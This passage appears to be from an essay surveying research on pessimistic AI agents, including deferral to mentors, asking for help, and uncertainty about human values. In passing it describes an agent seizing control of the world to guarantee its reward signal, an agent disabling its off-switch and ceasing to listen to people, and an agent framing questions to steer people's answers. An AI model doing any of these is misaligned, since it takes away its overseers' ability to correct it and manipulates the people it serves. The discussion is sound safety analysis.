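Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. The agent may still defer infinitely often. For example, if it defers with probability 1/t at step t, that probability tends to zero, but the expected number of deferrals grows without limit.

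Their main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before and that a program could recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, even if nobody tells it what E is or that E is bad.

The proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Because the two models agree until E happens, observations before then can't change the ratio of their weights. If the copy is in the confidence set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will choose another action, or defer to the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of 0.

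Like u3, this copy fits all the evidence and differs from its rival only about something that has never changed. In the small example, someone had to think of privacy and write down u3. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar candidate for every simple enough event, so it would also have one that penalizes the loss of close friendship, which u1, u2 and u3 all leave out.

The guarantee can require extreme caution. The probability that the agent ever causes E first is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep this bound at or below 1 per cent. The copy for a more complicated event usually has a lower starting weight, so β must be even higher. The designers can raise the starting weights by letting the mentor act alone for a while.

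Evidence can't separate the copy from the true model before E happens, so only a precedent, in which the mentor causes E first, can lift this kind of pessimism. If the rewards then continue, the agent knows the copy was wrong. This also applies to good events, so an agent this cautious would never introduce the first vaccine. If β were high enough to cover the event, it would also never be the first to abolish privacy, whatever people had said about the idea beforehand.

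The theorem is also limited to actions that bring about E immediately. Taking an action that will probably cause E years later is a different event, which may be much harder to recognise and so need a higher β. The theorem also requires the mentor to avoid the catastrophe when acting, but it doesn't require people to recognise every dangerous plan the agent might propose, which is much harder.

Even an extremely pessimistic agent doesn't just copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice as much. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high the pessimism parameter β is.

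Cohen also gives an example in which an agent is uncertain about what determines its reward. One hypothesis is that reward depends on its operators' satisfaction, and another is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that relied on the second might take over the world to make sure the right keys were pressed. A pessimistic agent that also took the first seriously would reject this plan because its operators would be unhappy. Cohen thinks this protection needs a much lower β than a guarantee against human extinction would.

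The performance and safety results both require the true world-model to be among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter can make this a weak assumption by including every world that a program could simulate, but then nobody can carry out the calculations. The performance results also hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. Cohen suggests approximating the minimum with an adversary that would search for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan does badly. He warns that practical shortcuts might lose the safety guarantee.

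Shah's concern is that, at a safe level of pessimism, the agent might simply defer to the mentor all the time.

### Asking for help

The mentor's time is limited, so the agent needs to know when to ask. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In a new kitchen, a vase is in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with the robot's training. Better learning from the same data can't settle the question, so Plaut wants the robot to notice that the situation is unfamiliar and ask.

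He uses a choice he calls "Heaven or Hell" to show why some outside help or extra assumption is necessary. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and neither can be undone. An agent that can learn only by trying can't tell which is which until it has chosen.

Plaut and his collaborators prove that an agent with a mentor can do better. They assume that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. With these and some standard learning assumptions, the agent can act so that both its requests for help and the total reward it loses relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. If requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a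 million. The result covers environments where mistakes are permanent. But the agent must measure similarity perfectly, and if it measured abolishing privacy as a small change, it would have no reason to ask.

A related result doesn't require a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its learned policy or abstains and earns 0. It knows that the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and that the reward can't fall too steeply with distance from it. If the policy earns 10 there and the reward falls by at most 3 points per unit, the agent can lose at most 5 points by acting 5 units away. The agent explores within a region where its possible losses are acceptable, which is larger if the agent will run for longer. It never explores situations too far away, even though acting in some of them might be valuable.

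This shows that a cautious agent can extend known territory by itself, but only under favourable conditions. Each new situation must arrive at random, regardless of what the agent did before, so that no action can spoil everything that follows, and abstaining must be safe. Neither condition holds for a decision to abolish privacy, or for the water gates in a flood.

Plaut's team has also tested whether agents ask for help at the right time. In the video game CoinRun, a program learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand wall. The team then let the program hand control to an expert and compared several triggers. Asking when the program was unsure of its next move worked fairly well, and so did asking at random moments. An ensemble and other, more elaborate detectors of unfamiliar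 situations did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

Random asking succeeded because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, so an episode that drags on is a sign that the program needs help. An agent that was competently doing damage might finish quickly and never ask. The program could also move around the level but had difficulty with the goal, which is the kind of error that matters here.

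In another experiment, the team told 12 language models that they could quit a task. The models used simulated tools on 144 tasks, and another language model rated their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Quitting can therefore reduce helpfulness only slightly when many tasks are harmless. Plaut acknowledges that merely reminding the models to be careful might have had a similar effect, which the experiment didn't test.

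A model's confidence can help decide when it should ask a person, even if its stated probabilities are wrong. Plaut's team tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. Models fine-tuned for conversation were poorly calibrated, so answers they gave a 90 per cent probability weren't necessarily right 90 per cent of the time. But answers with higher probabilities still tended to be correct more often. An engineer could therefore rank cases by probability and send the least certain to a person, but couldn't use the probabilities to choose a safe number of standard deviations.

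### Concern that fades as the models succeed

An agent could also adjust its pessimism according to how well its models have done so far. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent with a set of models that it updates by Bayes' rule, but which it fears may all be wrong. It values an action at

the average over models q of min over p of { E_p[u] + (1/λ)·R(p‖q) },

where p is an alternative to the model's distribution q, and R is relative entropy. For each model, this minimum is the soft minimum with t = 1/λ, so a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

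Lanzani lets λ depend on the evidence. After each observation, the agent takes the probability of the whole record under the best distribution from a much wider class and divides it by the record's probability under the agent's own best model. λ is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of observations and by a constant c. It tends to zero if one of the agent's models is right, so the agent comes to trust its models, but some concern remains if all of them are wrong.

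He illustrates the need for this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The agent considers only two models, one with a 90 per cent chance of heads and one with a 40 per cent chance. On each flip it can bet on either side, winning or losing 1 point, or stay out. The 40 per cent model fits the observed flips better, so an ordinary Bayesian eventually bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 points per bet, when it could have stayed out and lost nothing.

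With Lanzani's rule, λ settles at about 0.081/c. The bet on tails has a negative value when λ is above about 0.405, so the agent stays out if c is below 0.2. If c is 1, the agent keeps betting and losing. If the chance of heads really were 40 per cent, λ would fall to zero and the agent would rightly bet on tails.

Lanzani proves that for some choice of c, the agent's long-run average payoff is nearly as good as the best guaranteed payoff, and nearly as good as possible if one of its models is right. The result requires that the same model fit best whatever the agent does. Any rule in which the concern fades much faster or much more slowly fails on some decision problems. A lenient agent blames bad luck for its models' failures and can settle on the best reply to a wrong model. An overly demanding agent whose models are all wrong can end up following the worst-case rule over almost every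 possibility. The right c differs from one decision to another, so the designer still has to choose it.

The rule suits problems where the agent repeatedly sees the results of its actions. It would fail in the privacy story if applied directly to human judgements. All three candidate utilities fit the record perfectly, so the concern would fade to nothing and the agent would choose Novel for its high average. But that fit shows only that the utilities work in known territory. The concern should fade separately for different kinds of situation, which again requires a good measure of which situations are alike.

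Lanzani also finds that the agent can cycle between caution and boldness. Its models fit the results of a cautious action well, so it relaxes and tries something bolder. The models then fit poorly, and it becomes cautious again. He uses this to explain swings in central bank policy, since a bank can return to a conservative policy after a bad result. An agent that relaxed enough to try Novel might not be able to go back.

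### Can ordinary uncertainty do the work?

Shah thinks designers shouldn't, in principle, need to add pessimism through explicit risk aversion, because an agent that is uncertain about what people value already has a reason to find out before acting. Designers might still want it as a safety margin, though.

The small example supports the first part of his argument. An agent that maximises the average and acts at once picks Novel and expects 29 points. If it could first learn which candidate was correct, it would choose Novel under u1 and u2 and Familiar under u3, and expect

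0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 41.

It should therefore give up as many as 12 points for the answer. An agent following the worst-case rule would give up none. Without the answer, it chooses Familiar and its lowest score is 10. The answer doesn't raise that lowest score, because 10 is the best the agent can do if u3 is correct. Pessimism can thus remove the agent's reason to ask the question that would allow it to be less pessimistic. This doesn't always happen, since in Taylor's example a signal raised the lowest expected score from 3 to 3.75.

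But the averaging agent also stops asking once the weight of u3 is low enough. The answer saves 60 points if u3 is correct, so its expected value is 60 times that weight. If asking loses 1 point, the agent stops when the weight falls below about 1.7 per cent, and then carries out Novel. This is reasonable if the weight is reliable. Shah's safety margin is useful when it may not be, because an agent that has underestimated the weight by a factor of ten takes a one-in-six chance of losing 60 points to avoid losing 1.

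The agent also has to be able to ask. Hadfield-Menell's robot might ask Alice about the lava if it could, but if it had to choose a route immediately, it would still need a low prior or a cautious decision rule. Commenting on Cohen's agent, Shah describes risk aversion as one way to stop AI systems from taking drastic actions in new situations. He doubts that any method that ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still leave a useful agent.

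A similar limit applies to letting people switch the agent off. An agent that is unsure about people's values should treat an attempt to shut it down as evidence that it is doing something wrong. But Shah notes that the agent might prefer to disable the switch, learn all it can and then act on what it has learned. It may end up doing what people want if the true utility function is among its candidates. Otherwise, it can become certain of the wrong function and no longer have any reason to listen to them.

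### What asking cannot settle

All these methods treat an answer as evidence about a value that already exists. But people's values can leave a case undecided, as in Armstrong's example of the AI chief executive. Armstrong calls extending values to such cases "value extrapolation", and he has argued that fully understanding it is necessary, and almost sufficient, for aligning AI with what people want.

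His favourite historical example is the situation Abraham Lincoln faced at the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had decided whether the president could use force to prevent it. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it, while Lincoln claimed war powers to stop it. Both positions extended earlier precedents, and a more thorough search of the records wouldn't have shown that either was already the established answer.

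Even in such cases, inquiry can establish what a plan would bring about, uncover arguments that people have missed, and show which of their commitments conflict. Armstrong mentions a future with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which some ways of adding up well-being rank above a smaller, happier population. He would want people to examine the arguments before creating such a world, rather than discover a flaw afterwards.

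But when values are undecided, the way the agent asks can change the answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people accept Novel when the agent describes it as an end to secrets, and 30 per cent when it describes it as permanent surveillance. An agent that treats the first result as evidence against u3 could relax its own pessimism by choosing its words. It should at least check whether people give the same answers when the description changes, after they hear the opposing case, and after they have time to reflect. If the answers keep changing, more interviews of the same kind won't settle the matter.

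The agent could also ask how people want it to handle undecided cases. They may be unable to say what Novel is worth but still agree that nobody should carry it out before a long public debate, or that they don't want an agent to steer them into situations where their values give no guidance. People can hold these preferences about preferences more firmly than any view of the plan. But these preferences can also fail to give guidance, since some changes will come whatever the agent does.

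If two hypotheses about value disagree but no observation or human answer could ever favour one of them, RogerDearnaley would keep only one, chosen for example for its simplicity or its readiness to accept correction. This is risky here, because dropping u3 on grounds of simplicity would remove the only objection to Novel without anyone having answered it. Cohen and Hutter's theorem depends on keeping this kind of hypothesis.

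If there is no fact about Novel yet, ruling out u3 means people have decided not to extend their values that way. They may be entitled to decide this, but the agent can't discover the decision before they make it. Until then, however well the agent understands the present, it has a reason to keep u3 in its set and to prefer plans that leave people able to choose either way.
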